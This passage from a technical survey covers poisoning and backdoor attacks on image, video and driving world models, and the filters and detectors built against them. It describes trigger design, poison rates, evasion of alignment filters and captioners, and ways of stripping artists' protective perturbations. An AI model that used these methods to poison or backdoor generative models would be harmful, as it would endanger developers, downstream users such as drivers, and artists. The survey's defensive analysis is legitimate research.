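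The picture froze in 91.0% of 100 test videos, judging by the difference between neighbouring frames, and in 89.6% according to volunteers. When the trigger also required a certain word in the prompt and a faint pattern in the starting picture, the frame-based rate fell to 80.4%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model still works well without the trigger, but their figures give reason to doubt this. FVD on ordinary input, where lower is better, more than doubled from 345.7 to 759.1. They point out that other backdoors did as much damage or more in the same setup. Their attack is therefore competitive, but a buyer who measured the model's quality would still see a large drop.

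### A rider who disappears from the forecast

In *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), the attacker has much less access and can only add samples to the fine-tuning data. The target is a driving world model, a video generator that predicts what a car's front camera will record next. A separate planning program uses the model's internal representation of the predicted future to choose the car's path.

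The model learns to predict the last four frames of each eight-frame training sample from the first four. In the poisoned samples, Shuai and colleagues added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, which teaches the model that this rider will disappear. The planning program trained only on correct driving data.

The experiments used nuScenes, a public driving dataset with 28,130 training sequences. In the stronger of two settings, each pass through the data included 1,707 poisoned sequences. The paper gives this as 5%, although it is nearer 6% of the training sequences. The table shows results for tests in which the rider appeared in all four input frames. "Drives on" means that the planner kept going when it should have slowed, stopped or given way.

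| Poisoned share, as reported | Rider missing from all four predicted frames | Planner drives on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The clean model also lost the rider in almost a fifth of the tests, so the poison didn't cause every failure in the lower rows. The backdoor also took effect without its trigger. A rider in blue vanished 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9%. On ordinary scenes, the poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one, so normal quality checks wouldn't have exposed the poisoning.

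The main weakness is the size of the test. For the 5% setting, the paper lists only 28 validation sequences with the rider, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5%, so the number of tests behind the percentages is unclear. The planner also never controlled a car, even in simulation, where its choices would have affected what the camera saw next. Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one system with one trigger.

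Even so, this is the closest of the three attacks to what an outsider could do, because the developer trains the model in the normal way. The samples have no captions, so new captions can't remove the poison, and the frames the model learns to predict are genuine. An image-to-video generator, which continues a picture supplied by the user, might learn the same kind of association from edited clips. But the poisoned sequences went straight into a small, specialised dataset without having to get past a crawler or a filter.

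### How a planted clip could reach a training set

No published experiment seems to have tested web poisoning of a text-to-video generator, either with clips posted online or in an equivalent simulation. Whether such an attack would work has to be judged from how developers obtain and process videos.

According to *MiraData* (2024), WebVid-10M was the open dataset most commonly used for video generation. Its captions averaged 12 words and came from the web, so false ones could have reached a model unchanged. *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), a survey, describes WebVid-10M as 10.7 million clips, mainly from stock-footage sites such as Shutterstock. Its makers distributed only web addresses and captions, which makes split-view poisoning possible. But an attacker can't take over the addresses by waiting for the domain to expire while the stock-footage company is still operating. The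 list may have been unavailable since February 2024, when Shutterstock demanded its removal.

Newer datasets give attackers fewer of these opportunities. *ViMix-14M* (2025) combines 13.7 million videos from seven earlier datasets, with new captions written by Alibaba's Qwen. Users can obtain the videos without crawling the web, which should prevent attackers from swapping them later, and the new captions should correct most false ones. But the combined dataset could still inherit a clip with altered frames from one of its sources.

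Large video platforms also make it difficult to swap videos. On YouTube, an owner can't replace a video, and any new upload gets a new address (*Replace or delete your video*). An attacker therefore can't change the footage at an address already in a dataset, whereas someone who buys an expired domain can change the pictures at its addresses.

An owner can still cut out the beginning, middle or end of a YouTube video without changing its address, according to YouTube's *Trim your videos*. If a dataset identifies a clip by its address and its start and end times, cutting the opening shifts everything after it, so the old caption could end up paired with a different part of the video, whether or not anyone intended this. But the owner can only use footage that was already in the video, and YouTube may refuse such edits to videos with more than 100,000 views. A developer who captions the clips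 after downloading them would avoid the problem.

The remaining route is to publish videos and wait for a crawler to collect them. Outsiders know little about where developers get their videos. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), which traced the origins of 104 video datasets, found that the data sources of recent video generators were often undocumented. The attacks above also don't show how many clips an attacker would need, since all of them poisoned small fine-tuning sets.

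### Whether perturbations survive in video

If a captioner describes each clip correctly, an attacker could use clean-label poison, as with images, but the perturbation would have to survive compression, cutting and the video encoder. The best evidence comes from people who protect themselves by perturbing videos of their own faces or movements so that a generator fine-tuned on the videos learns badly.

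Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that moves a video $V$ as far as possible from its normal latent:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \lVert \mathcal{E}(V+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(V)\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the video encoder and $\eta$ limits the change to any pixel value. Nightshade moves a picture's latent towards that of a chosen substitute, but this perturbation only has to move the latent away from its original value. The perturbation can spoil what the model learns about a face, but it doesn't train the model to generate anything in particular.

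Perturbations computed separately for each frame disrupted the first frames and then lost their effect, because the encoder combines each frame with earlier ones and so dilutes a change designed for a single frame. A perturbation computed for a whole video was very strong, but training pipelines routinely trim videos, and cutting a 25-frame video to its last nine frames removed most of the effect.

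Averaging neighbouring frames is just as damaging. If the perturbations in $k$ frames are unrelated, averaging them shrinks the perturbation to about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its size, while the picture changes little if nothing moves quickly. A pattern that stays the same from frame to frame doesn't shrink. *Disrupting Style Mimicry Attacks on Video Imagery* (2024) found that averaging weakens perturbations made frame by frame, and introduced Gimbal, a method that withstands averaging but protects frames from image generators, not video generators.

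Huang and colleagues therefore computed one nine-frame pattern per person, kept its frames similar to each other, and repeated it throughout every video. They fine-tuned the open video generator LTX-2.3 on 15 perturbed clips of each person and used face recognition to compare the generated faces with the person's real face. With unaltered clips, the similarity was 0.623. Lower figures in the table mean the perturbation worked better.

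| Perturbation | No filter | Box filter | Gaussian filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed separately for each video | 0.001 | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.503 |
| One repeated pattern | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.097 |

The repeated pattern survived all three ways of smoothing a video over time, but it lowered picture quality. Video with the pattern scored 85, on a scale where unaltered video scored 100 and video with random noise of the same strength scored 94. The researchers also had full access to the video encoder, which an outsider wouldn't have for a private model.

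Uploading a video usually compresses it again. A 2026 competition on protecting videos tested the effect of this with H.264, a common compression standard. Each team perturbed ten clips of one person, and the organisers fine-tuned Wan2.2 on them and scored the protection from 0 to 100. *KVeil* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, whose score fell from 46.9 to 34.2 after recompression. The second team's score fell only from 44.8 to 43.8, and the third's from 48.1 to 46.6, so compression doesn't necessarily remove a perturbation. How much protection remained is harder to judge, because unaltered clips don't score zero on this scale and the fine-tuning results don't include a score for them.

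Perturbations can also make it harder for video generators to learn movement. *ChronoLock* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two older generators, ZeroScope and ModelScope, on clean and perturbed clips of sports and other actions. People preferred the results of the model trained on clean clips 68% of the time and those of the model trained on perturbed clips 32%, where an even split would mean no effect. Blurring and mirroring the sports clips raised the perturbed side's share to between 38% and 45%, depending on the question, so simple processing removed much of the effect. *ChronoLock* didn't test recompression.

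In all these experiments, every clip in the fine-tuning set was perturbed. An attacker who posted poisoned clips for a crawler to collect would have to overcome the effect of clean clips of the same subject. The attacker would also want the model to learn a particular false association, which is harder than making it learn badly.

### From poisoned pictures to video

Planting pictures may be easier than planting clips, and there are two ways the poison could carry over.

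A developer might build a video generator from an image generator that is already poisoned. Wang and colleagues describe two common approaches. Some developers add new layers for motion and train only those, while others also retrain the image layers on a mix of pictures and clips. If a model draws cats for "dog", training only the new layers would very probably make it produce moving cats, because the weights that cause the mistake don't change. Retraining the image layers with correctly captioned clips of dogs would gradually counteract the mistake. Nightshade's effect on image generators largely survived training on 200,000 clean pictures, but video training can involve hundreds of millions of clips.

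The poisoned pictures might instead be among the still images that a video generator trains on directly. Dirty-label poison should work much as it does in an image generator if the false captions survive, because the loss treats a still image as a very short video. Whether clean-label poison works depends on the encoder. Huang and colleagues could perturb a single picture so strongly that the video encoder's reconstruction came out almost black, so these encoders aren't immune. But they computed the perturbation for that specific encoder, whereas the Nightshade pictures that artists have already posted target the encoders of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

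Existing protections for pictures don't work well on video. Huang and colleagues applied three of them to every frame of a video, and face similarity fell only from 0.623 to between 0.431 and 0.585. Li and colleagues also report that methods designed for image generators transfer poorly to current video generators. They attribute this partly to newer encoders, whose output changes little in response to small perturbations. Today's clean-label pictures would therefore probably have little effect on a video generator, though both findings concern perturbations that protect a face or a style, not ones that replace a concept.

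Researchers could fairly easily test whether Nightshade's poisoning carries over to video. They could add motion layers to an image generator poisoned with Nightshade, or mix Nightshade pictures into the still-image stage of a small video generator's training, and then ask for videos of dogs. Neither test appears to have been published.

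## Finding poisoned samples before training

A developer who collects pictures from the web can look for poisoned samples before training, but catching half of them helps very little. The Nightshade attack usually works with 50 samples for a concept, so an attacker who has planted 300 will probably succeed unless a filter removes more than five out of six. The attacker can also post more poisoned pictures to replace the ones removed, while the developer usually has to discard more clean data to catch more poison.

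Shan and colleagues tested several filters on their own attacks, with 300 poisoned samples for each concept. Wu and colleagues did the same for adversarial mislabelling, using the captioner CogVLM and the four pairs of concepts on which the attack had worked best. Each filter scores every image-caption pair and discards those with the worst scores. The false positive rate is the share of clean pairs it discards.

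| Filter | Kind of poison | Poison caught | False positive rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | Shan and colleagues |
| Training loss | Mislabelling | 45% | 5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Image quality | Mislabelling | 6% | 5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Caption quality | Mislabelling | 1% | 5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Alignment | Dirty-label | 89% | 10% | Shan and colleagues |
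| Alignment | Nightshade | 47% | 10% | Shan and colleagues |
| Alignment | Mislabelling | 100% | 5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Alignment | Mislabelling, adapted to the filter | 6% | 5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Alignment | Mislabelling, made for unknown captioners | 13% | 5% | Wu and colleagues |

A filter that discarded 5% of all pairs at random would remove about 5% of the poison, so some of these filters are no better than chance. The group that makes Nightshade ran both studies, designing the attacks and choosing the filters. A company with money at stake might build better filters.

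### Loss, gradients and quality scores

A poisoned pair should have a high training loss on a clean model, because it contradicts what the model has already learned. The developer can therefore compute the loss of every new pair on a clean model and discard the pairs with the highest loss. This removed just under half of the 300 Nightshade samples, leaving about 159, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%. In the mislabelling test, about 69 of 125 samples would have remained, and Wu and colleagues' earlier results suggest that the attack would still work more than 80% of the time with that many.

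The filter does poorly because web data contains many clean pairs with a high loss, such as those with rare subjects or odd captions. According to both studies, these are often the pairs a model most needs to learn from. A developer usually collects new data to improve on things the old model handles badly, and this filter would throw out many examples of them.

A related check is to look for samples with unusual gradients. A sample's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights, and a poisoned sample should push them in an unusual direction. Shan and colleagues found that this check caught less than 32% of Nightshade samples. Clean pictures of one concept probably push the weights in such varied directions that the poisoned ones don't stand out.

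Wu and colleagues tested a model that scores how attractive an image looks. It did not give poisoned images low scores, even though the perturbation is a kind of noise and even when they doubled its size. They also scored captions by how closely their wording resembled that of known good captions. This failed completely because a captioner writes just as fluently when it describes a cat that isn't in the image.

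### Counting how often a concept appears

Someone who attacks the word "dog" has to add pictures captioned with "dog" or related words, so a developer could watch for concepts that suddenly become more common. Shan and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B. On average, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples, although nobody had poisoned either. Adding 300 poisoned samples to their small model's training data changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the attacked concepts. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would therefore also flag many harmless concepts.

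That model had an average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each concept, so 300 poisoned samples raised the count by only 13%. In an update of 100,000 pairs, an average concept would have about 160 related pairs, and 300 poisoned samples would nearly triple that. Counting pairs per concept should therefore work much better for updates than for training from scratch. It would still produce false alarms, because news and fashion also make some subjects more common. But an alarm for one word narrows the search to a few hundred pictures, which people could check by hand if the poison is visible.

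### Comparing the picture with its caption

An alignment filter caught 89% of dirty-label poison, as expected, since the picture and the caption disagree. It caught only 47% of Nightshade samples, and removing those lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%. Shan and colleagues explain that CLIP learns to respond mostly to what a picture shows overall, whereas a generator's image encoder learns to preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture, and Nightshade's perturbation changes that detail.

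Basic mislabelling poison is much easier to catch this way, because it pairs a caption about a cat with a picture of a statue. The filter caught all of it at a 5% false positive rate. Machine-written captions may have helped, since they tend to fit clean pictures better than alt text does, so a false one stands out more. Adapting the attack to the filter cut the share caught from 100% to 6%.

The alignment filter caught only 13% of the pictures made for unknown captioners, even though Wu and colleagues hadn't designed them to get past a filter. These pictures are more worrying in one respect, because an attacker may not need to know about the filter to get past it.

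Alignment filters also detect no mismatch when a caption is accurate but omits the poisoned detail, as with the logos and biases described earlier. Neither study tested its filters on such samples or on video.

### What false positives cost

Suppose a developer has a billion pictures, including 20,000 poisoned pictures targeting the word "dog", roughly the number estimated earlier for a dataset of this size. Even if a filter with a 5% false positive rate caught every poisoned picture, it would also discard about 50 million clean ones, or 2,500 for each poisoned picture.

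The developer could ask people to check the flagged pictures and put the clean ones back. At five seconds per picture, this would take one person about 35 years of full-time work. People would also catch only the poison they can see, such as a statue captioned as a cat, and would miss a picture of a dog that was altered with Nightshade and captioned as a dog.

Some filters discard more useful pictures than others. Developers already discard pairs with a low match score, and may be glad to lose another 5% of badly matched ones. Discarding the 5% with the highest loss is worse, because it removes rare subjects from the data. If developers applied four filters in turn, and each discarded a random 5% of what was left, they would lose about 185 million of the billion pictures.

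### Rewriting captions and altering pictures

A developer can try to make poisoned pairs harmless by replacing their captions instead of discarding the pairs. New captions correct dirty-label poison but do little against Nightshade. When Shan and colleagues used the captioning model BLIP to recaption a whole poisoned dataset, the new captions usually still named the attacked concept or a related one, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%.

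To protect the captioner, a developer can compress or blur a copy of each picture, have the captioner describe the copy, and train the generator on the original, so the training pictures lose no quality. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the captioner mislabelled none of the perturbed pictures after JPEG compression, 11% after blurring and 26% after they added random noise. With pictures adapted to survive compression, the rates rose to 89%, 42% and 63%, making compression the worst of the three defences instead of the best. The pictures made for unknown captioners also survived all three treatments at least 70% of the time.

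This method doesn't work against Nightshade, because Nightshade's perturbation affects the generator rather than the captioner. To counter it, the developer would have to train the generator on the compressed or blurred pictures themselves, and the generator would learn to draw blurred pictures.

Developers could also compare captions from several models. Nvidia's generator SANA was trained on pictures that each had captions from more than one model, and a program chose among them partly by CLIP score. Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement with three captioners on the adapted pictures. When the program always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, it chose a false one 99% of the time, and the attack on the generator succeeded 84% of the time. When the program chose more randomly, 38% of the chosen captions were false, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. The 38% is close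 to the one in three expected if the perturbation misled only one of the three captioners.

A developer could make better use of the three captions by discarding any picture on which they disagree about the main subject. The study didn't test this, but it might work fairly well, since a perturbation made for one captioner rarely misled another, and even most of the pictures made for unknown captioners failed to mislead CogVLM. But captioners also disagree about clean pictures, so this check would discard some of those too, and it would triple the computation needed for captioning.

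### Purification with a diffusion model

DiffPure, a method first developed to protect image classifiers, adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise masks the perturbation, and the model rebuilds the picture from what it learned about natural images in training. On the adapted pictures that had survived JPEG compression, DiffPure reduced mislabelling to 1.7%, the lowest rate of any defence Wu and colleagues tested on them.

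Purifying the pictures removed detail that the captioner needed. The average CLIP score between a clean picture and its caption fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers often discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would have removed more than a quarter of the training set. A generator trained on the purified pictures and their new captions was clearly worse than a normal one.

Purification also took a lot of computing. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, one card would need about 1,400 years to purify a billion pictures. Newer cards are much faster, but a developer would still need a lot of computing to deal with a very small number of poisoned pictures. The damage to captions may be easier to fix, because the researchers used DiffPure's default settings and a model trained on ImageNet, and today's image generators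 can rebuild a picture with far more detail.

Another approach is to leave the pictures alone and use an image encoder that reacts less to perturbations. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes such an encoder and reports that it made a generator more robust when fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic with different amounts of Nightshade poison and perturbations of different sizes. This approach has no false positives. But a generator learns from one particular encoder's latents, so changing the encoder is easier when training a new model than when updating an old one.

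### How LightShed recognises Nightshade

The best published detector, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), relies on Nightshade being publicly available. The researchers ran public protection tools on their own pictures to get copies with and without the perturbation, then trained a network on these pairs to recognise the marks each tool leaves. In the test, it caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones.

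Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how it works. LightShed is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it again. An ordinary autoencoder tries to reproduce the picture, but this one learns to suppress what the picture shows and to output only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. If the picture is clean, the output should be almost blank. LightShed measures this with Shannon entropy:

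$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the output with the value $v$. A blank output has only one value, so its entropy is 0, and a varied output has a higher entropy. LightShed flags the picture if the entropy is above a threshold, about 0.07 by default. It can then subtract the perturbation to get a cleaned picture, $x - \hat\delta$.

LightShed works because Nightshade's perturbations resemble each other. They vary with the picture, but the same program generates them all for the same purpose, and a network can learn the pattern from enough examples. The loss and alignment filters don't learn from such examples. They rely on side effects of poisoning that many clean pairs also show, which is probably why LightShed does so much better.

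LightShed's false positive rate matters more than the 0.02% of Nightshade pictures it misses. A test on a few thousand clean pictures could easily miss an error rate of one in 10,000. In a set of a billion pictures, that rate would wrongly discard 100,000 clean ones, far fewer than the 50 million discarded at a 5% rate.

### Tools that LightShed hasn't seen

Foerster and colleagues report that a single trained model can recognise perturbations from several tools. But the model was trained on examples from public tools, and someone who wants to poison a model secretly has no reason to publish their tool. The 99.98% result is therefore good evidence that a company could find pictures that artists have altered with Nightshade, but much weaker evidence that it could find pictures poisoned with a private method.

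*A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a later study by Martin and colleagues, gives some idea of what LightShed responds to. They added perturbations from Nightshade and Glaze, along with random noise, to a clean picture through six masks at eight strengths, making 48 versions for each of the three.

| What they added | Versions that LightShed flagged |
|---|---|
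| Nightshade perturbation | 94% |
| Glaze perturbation | 50% |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 100% |
| Random noise | 77% |
| Random noise, enlarged four times | 0% |

The masks and low strengths weakened the perturbations, so these rates should be lower than those for real Nightshade and Glaze pictures. LightShed flagged random noise most of the time although it was harmless, which suggests that grainy photographs could cause false positives. It never flagged the enlarged noise, so it misses some kinds of change entirely. But that noise wasn't poison either, and nobody has shown that a perturbation with the same texture could poison a generator.

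In the small test shown in the table, using both Nightshade and Glaze made the perturbation easier to detect than using either one alone, which is a drawback for artists who combine them. According to Scientific American, Zhao recommends running a picture through Nightshade first and then Glaze, and one artist it describes does this with every piece.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, question how well LightShed removes perturbations. They tested a version that LightShed's makers had trained for Mist, another tool that artists use against style copying. They cleaned pictures of cats with it, then generated more cats using a method that learns a new concept from five examples. Fifteen people compared the results with cats generated from pictures that had never been perturbed, and preferred the latter more than 85% of the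 time. The researchers concluded that LightShed hadn't effectively removed Mist.

However, the same people's judgments showed no statistically significant difference between the results from clean pictures and those from uncleaned Mist pictures. If Mist did little harm, LightShed may have damaged the pictures rather than failed to remove the perturbation. The test was also too small to settle the matter, with 100 comparisons split among five conditions. It concerns only removal, which a developer who discards flagged pictures doesn't need.

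### Whether perturbations can protect artists

The Chicago group behind Nightshade expected people to build detectors for its poisoned images. Shan told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI*, that there might be ways to tell poisoned images from clean ones and that companies had plenty of people to look for them. The group has written that detection helps artists if companies leave the flagged images out of their training data.

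The group has also updated Glaze in response to attacks. One attack adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a model that removes noise. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the group replied that this attack and DiffPure lower picture quality, and that Glaze 2.1 resists such attacks better. *GLEAN* reports promising results from its own removal method, which was trained on pictures from version 2.1. The University of Chicago website mentions no comparable change for version 2.2. The newest Nightshade release is more than a year older than LightShed.

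Updates to perturbation tools can't help pictures that are already online. An artist perturbs a picture once, and anyone who saves a copy can try new removal methods on it for years. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Gautam Kamath, who calls the tools "not future-proof tools". The quality of the cleaned picture also depends on the art. Martin and colleagues note that flat, smooth pictures are easier to clean, while busy textures hide a perturbation better.

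Removing the protection from images no longer takes special software. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts as simple as "Denoise this image". They tested six protection methods, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. In one test, they fine-tuned a generator on Van Gogh paintings and used CLIP to classify the style of its output. When the paintings were protected with Mist, Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three predictions 1.3% of the time. This rose to 48.2% after cleaning with an earlier removal method and to 74.6% after cleaning with FLUX. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the top prediction only 4.1% of the time, so the copy of the style was far from perfect.

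GPT-4o did better still in the test with cats. More than 80% of the time, people thought the pictures generated from its cleaned versions fitted the description of a cat better than those generated from the original clean pictures. GPT-4o had probably redrawn the cats to look more typical. Redrawing is fine for someone who wants pictures of cats, but it could remove some of an artist's brushwork, which is a problem for anyone trying to copy it.

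The researchers also tried to build protections that would survive cleaning. They adapted a method that protects photographs of faces by running the cleaning model at every step while computing the perturbation, but only 17% of the 17 faces stayed protected after cleaning. Their second attempt, with a method that marks pictures so that owners can trace them, failed completely. Both attempts came from the people who developed the attack, so better designs may exist, but nothing published so far suggests that artists can rely on a perturbation to last.

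### Detection as a way to opt out

Shan and colleagues argue that a company that filters out Nightshade pictures gives many artists what they want, which is to keep their work out of training. The perturbation therefore works as a "do-not-train" mark. Unlike a written request, it gives the company a reason to comply, because a picture that the filter misses may harm the model.

The argument for discarding poisoned pictures rather than cleaning them is fairly strong for a company with a billion pictures. It loses almost nothing by discarding a few hundred thousand, while cleaning them would take extra work and might leave some poison behind. If a detector is as accurate as LightShed, discarding is the obvious choice, so better detection leads to fewer artists' pictures in the training data.

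The argument is much weaker for someone who wants to copy one artist. That person may have only 20 pictures, all perturbed, and discarding them would leave nothing to train on. An image generator can clean them in minutes. Foerster had this risk in mind when she said, in a University of Cambridge announcement, that artists need to know they are still at risk. Her team shares its code only on request and for research, according to the LightShed website, but this restriction matters less now that general image generators can remove many perturbations.

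Detection also removes the deterrent that Nightshade's makers intended, which was to make training on pictures without permission so risky that companies would pay for licences. A company that can find nearly every Nightshade picture can discard those and keep training on everyone else's without paying, so the tool would protect only the artists who use it.

Perturbing a single picture to opt out this way can also take hours, according to Scientific American, and artists can sometimes see the change. It doesn't withdraw work that companies have already collected, because those copies have no perturbation for a detector to find.

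## Detecting and repairing a poisoned model

Filters miss some poisoned samples, and people who download a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. They can search for a hidden trigger or check whether the model still responds properly to ordinary prompts. Nearly all published detectors are designed to find triggers.

A trigger can be any character, word or phrase, so nobody can try every possibility in advance. Most detectors check each prompt as a user submits it, so a service can block suspicious ones. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) calls these input-level methods and distinguishes them from methods that work during training or on the model as a whole. Input-level methods can protect users from a trigger, but they can't show that a model has none.

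### Signals inside the model

Some detectors examine a model's cross-attention maps, which normally differ from word to word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own, probably because it has to override those words to force the attacker's picture. Their simpler test measures how much the maps differ:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\rVert_F$$

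Here $L$ is the number of words or word pieces in the prompt, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for the $i$-th one, averaged over all denoising steps, and $\bar{M}$ is the mean of the maps. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences. A prompt with $F$ below 2.5 counts as suspicious. A second test uses a classifier trained on how the maps vary together.

Both tests were tried on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against two attacks, Rickrolling the Artist and VillanDiffusion, the latter of which hides a backdoor in a small add-on file. The simpler test caught 98% of triggered prompts for Rickrolling the Artist and 96% for VillanDiffusion. Going by the published precision figures, it also wrongly flagged about 8% of clean prompts for Rickrolling the Artist and about 50% for VillanDiffusion. The other test lowered the false-alarm rate for VillanDiffusion to about 24%.

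In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the same group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later studied how the attention maps change between denoising steps. They focused on the marker that ends every prompt, whose vector summarises the whole text. During the first steps, this marker's map changes faster than the average map if the prompt is clean, and more slowly if it contains a trigger. The method needs five or six of the 50 denoising steps and takes about 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3 seconds for T2IShield.

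In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) present NaviT2I, a detector that needs only the first step of image generation. It masks one word of the prompt at a time and measures how much the outputs of the model's layers change. If masking one word has a far larger effect than masking the others, that word is probably a trigger. This takes 7% to 14% of the time needed to generate a picture. To justify using only the first step, the researchers switched prompts partway through generation. The picture followed the earlier prompt even when the later one was used for more of the steps.

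These methods depend on particular symptoms, which a new attack might not have. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small network on clean prompts only, to predict how attention, latents and estimated noise change from one step to the next. They treat a prompt as suspicious if the prediction is badly wrong. If the prediction error on clean prompts is at most $\eta$ and a trigger shifts a step by $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the error on a triggered prompt is at least $\lVert\delta\rVert-\eta$. The two ranges can't overlap if $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is more than $2\eta$, but a trigger with a weaker effect could go unnoticed. The researchers report that their method works better than earlier ones, and they tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, which use transformers, as well as on older designs.

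### Signals in the pictures

All these methods need the model's weights, but someone who uses a model through a website sees only prompts and pictures. For this situation, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, add random phrases such as "Iron Man" to a prompt, generate a picture for each version, and measure how similar the pictures are. A clean prompt should give varied pictures, while one containing a trigger should keep producing the attacker's picture. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, the method caught 72% to 95% of triggered prompts. They acknowledge that it works less well when the backdoored pictures are as varied as normal ones, as with the dog-to-cat backdoor.

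*BlackMirror* looks for signs of poisoning by comparing the picture with the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. A discrepancy, such as an unrequested cat or a missing dog, is suspicious, but ordinary models also add unrequested objects such as trees. The method therefore removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five more pictures, and checks whether the discrepancy persists. Similar checks cover added patches and changed styles. Without the check for persistence, the method flagged 93% of clean prompts.

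### Detection rates and false alarms

Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Attention Analysis paper compares three detectors on five attacks. The table shows AUC, the probability that a detector gives a triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a clean one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | How the attacker plants it | T2IShield (simpler test) | UFID | Dynamic Attention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
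| Rickrolling the Artist | Retrains the text encoder | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Adds a small file of extra weights | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| IBA | Retrains the text encoder, with sentence structure as the trigger | 94% | 66% | 98% |
| EvilEdit | Edits the cross-attention weights | 57% | 53% | 80% |
| BadT2I | Fine-tunes on poisoned pairs with a changed loss | 60% | 70% | 61% |

BadT2I, the dog-to-cat kind of backdoor that Zhai, Dong and colleagues built in 2023, is the closest of the five to data poisoning, and all three detectors did poorly on it. A detector with a high AUC can also fail in practice. T2IShield's scores separated IBA's triggered prompts from clean ones fairly well, but its preset threshold missed nearly all the triggered prompts.

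An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to avoid it. Wang and colleagues modified EvilEdit so that it left the end marker unchanged. Their detector's AUC fell only from 86% to 83%, while the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%.

*BlackMirror* compares detectors on eight attack settings in Stable Diffusion 1.5, including two in which BadT2I adds a patch or changes the style. GrainPS, from *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025), checks each word for a mismatch between its meaning and its effect on attention. The table gives averages, which for GrainPS cover only four of the settings.

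| Detector | Access needed | Triggered prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Weights | 43% | 45% |
| UFID | Prompts and pictures | 80% | 49% |
| NaviT2I | Weights | 85% | 9% |
| GrainPS | Weights | 91% | 8% |
| BlackMirror | Prompts and pictures | 95% | 15% |

T2IShield did much worse in *BlackMirror*'s tests than in its own paper. Against the Rickrolling attack, it caught 66% of triggered prompts instead of 98%, and wrongly flagged 53% of clean ones instead of about 8%. Results evidently depend heavily on the setup, and researchers tend to report that their own detector performs best. Many of *BlackMirror*'s percentages are also consistent with groups of only 25 to 35 prompts, so small differences mean little.

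Even the lowest false alarm rates are too high for blocking prompts automatically. If a service received a million prompts a day and 100 of them contained a trigger, NaviT2I would catch about 85 of those but also flag more than 90,000 clean prompts. A detector like this is more useful for choosing which prompts to examine further.

### Attacks without a trigger

All of these tests used triggers. Most of the methods would probably miss the logo that Jang and colleagues planted without one, because no word in the prompt has an unusual effect. The network in Li and colleagues' method also learns normal behaviour from the suspect model itself, so anything the model does on ordinary prompts counts as normal.

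*BlackMirror*'s method has a better chance. It should flag a model that draws cats for "dog", since the dog is missing and the cat keeps appearing. A logo is harder to detect, because the recommended threshold effectively requires an unrequested object to appear in all five extra pictures. Jang and colleagues' strongest attack without a trigger put the logo in only 45% of pictures, so the chance of it appearing in all five is about 2%. A lower threshold would detect more logos, but would also flag more harmless additions.

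A slight bias doesn't show in any single picture, so finding it requires comparing many pictures with those from a trusted model. In Naseh and colleagues' experiments, the share of dark-skinned doctors rose from 13% to 33% for prompts with only one of the two trigger words. By a standard calculation, about 70 pictures from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting that change at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 13% to 16% would take about 2,200 from each. Testing 1,000 features this way would also produce about 50 false alarms.

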